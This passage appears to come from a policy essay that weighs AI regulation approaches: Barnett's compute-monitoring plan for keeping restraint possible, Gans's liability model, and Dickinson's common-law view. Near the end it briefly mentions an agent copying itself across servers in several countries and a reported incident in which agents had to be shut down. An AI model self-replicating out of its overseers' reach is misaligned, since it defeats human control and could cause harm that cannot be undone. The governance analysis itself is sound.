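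His plan relies on the fact that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. Governments could therefore put large groups of chips into monitored data centres, forbid training above a set amount of computing, and let everyone keep using existing models. These controls are no longer enough once someone has trained a dangerous model. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and training leaves many copies on different machines. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

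Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraint. He judges that five, including better training methods and the release of a dangerous model, would be almost impossible to reverse, and that another six would be difficult. Because nobody can know in advance when it will be too late, he recommends starting now with measures short of a halt. Governments would track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, require developers to report what their models can do, and start exchanging information with rivals.

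The argument is strongest as a case for insurance. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance governments will one day want to restrain AI, that early measures would save their ability to do so in 30 per cent of those cases, and that this ability would then be worth $1 trillion. The measures would be worth 0.1 × 0.3 × $1 trillion, or $30 billion, so they would be well worth buying for $5 billion. If the chance of wanting restraint were only 1 per cent, they would be worth $3 billion, which is less than they cost.

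One reply is that the measures are more burdensome than Barnett suggests. He would require new chips to report their location continuously in order to work, and would steer small buyers towards renting computing power from large cloud companies. Those buyers already exist and would object, as would anyone worried about giving a few cloud companies more power. The reporting duties look much easier to defend as a light burden.

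AI development may also be further along than Barnett's plan assumes. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop another model that is directly harmful, and he treats today's models as not yet able to do this. METR's later estimate that AI had helped Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast makes this less certain. If such a model already exists, governments would also have to monitor how people use it, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult. He also classes the political influence of AI companies as reversible, which seems optimistic after the defeats of local governments in Denton and Austin.

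### Making companies pay for harm afterwards

The economist Joshua Gans compares early and late regulation in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024). In his model, society can develop two competing technologies over two periods, and either might turn out to be harmful. The regulator can ban a harmful technology's use, ban research on it, tax it, or make companies liable for damages after harm occurs. Liability does at least as well as a tax, which does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on research ranks last.

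Suppose each improvement to a technology adds 10 in benefits, and using it causes 15 in harm. After one improvement, using it makes society 5 worse off (10 − 15), but after two it makes society 5 better off (20 − 15). A permanent ban on use prevents the loss but gives up the later gain. A tax of 15 stops companies from using the technology after one improvement and lets them use it after two. A research ban does worst because companies keep using the early version, which does more harm than good.

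Another advantage of liability is that it affects the competing technology, whose dangers nobody knows yet. The regulator in the model taxes only proven harm, but a company that might have to pay damages later considers the risk now. If there is a 30 per cent chance of harm of 15, the company's expected damages are 4.5, provided it can afford to pay the full 15.

These results assume that people learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it, and that safe use lowers the estimated chance of harm. If that chance starts at 40 per cent and half the economy uses the technology safely for one period, it falls to 25 per cent. The results also assume that the harm is moderate, so that enough improvement can outweigh it, and that damages cannot exceed what the technology earns. Gans admits that even this limit on damages is a relatively optimistic view of how liability works in practice,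 and says it is one reason bans are easier to impose.

The assumptions hold for many harms from AI, such as faulty code or false statements about a person, but not for irreversible harm. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe, people cannot learn from using the technology in time to prevent it. A company also cannot pay for damage much larger than its own value. A company worth $500 billion that runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage has an expected loss of at most $5 billion, while the expected harm is $100 billion.

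Gans says that very large harm strengthens the case for bans, and he leaves irreversibility to future work. He also considers that laboratories might discover harm before anyone uses the technology. That possibility is a reason for caution and for research to find the danger first, which supports testing requirements like the one in clause (e).

He argues in a footnote that a regulator who bans a harmful technology will be tempted to lift the ban once the technology has improved enough for its benefits to exceed its harms. Researchers who expect this will keep working on the technology. The American ban on supersonic flight is following roughly this course, although the new designs also reduce the harm.

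### Leaving new technology to the courts

Dickinson favors passing almost no new statutes about technology. He thinks the common law, the general rules on matters like negligence and fraud that judges have developed case by case, can already deal with most new technology. For example, if a chatbot falsely says that someone went to prison, that person can sue the chatbot's company for defamation. Liability depends on whether the company was at fault in publishing the statement, so it doesn't matter that no human wrote it.

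Courts can also handle cases about machines that nobody fully understands. When Toyota drivers sued over cars that accelerated by themselves, a federal judge let their cases proceed even though their expert could not identify the exact software fault. If a type of accident normally happens only through carelessness, a court can presume carelessness and require the company to rebut it.

Judges can see the facts of a real dispute, while legislators who act early have to guess, and large companies are better placed than the public to influence the guess. Dickinson adds that early rules stop experiments, so nobody ever sees the benefits they would have had. This is a fair criticism of many advance bans. Michigan's ban on cloning human embryos, for example, covered research that patients later wanted.

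Dickinson's history is selective, however. He writes about fears of printing, comic books and lifts that now look exaggerated, whereas Gans begins with leaded petrol and the gases that damaged the ozone layer, where governments had to force a change after years of harm. A lawsuit also needs a victim who can show what caused the injury and a defendant who can pay. If an agent copied itself across servers in several countries, a court might find neither, and damages would not remove the copies. Dickinson acknowledges that new technology sometimes needs new law and that opaque AI systems make fault hard to prove, but he does not show how suing afterwards would work for that kind of harm.

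The aftermath of the break-in at Hugging Face partly supports waiting. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill requiring safeguards (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). They could point to a real event instead of a forecast, and members of both parties could agree on what had happened. But they had time to respond only because the agents had injured nobody and OpenAI could still shut them down.
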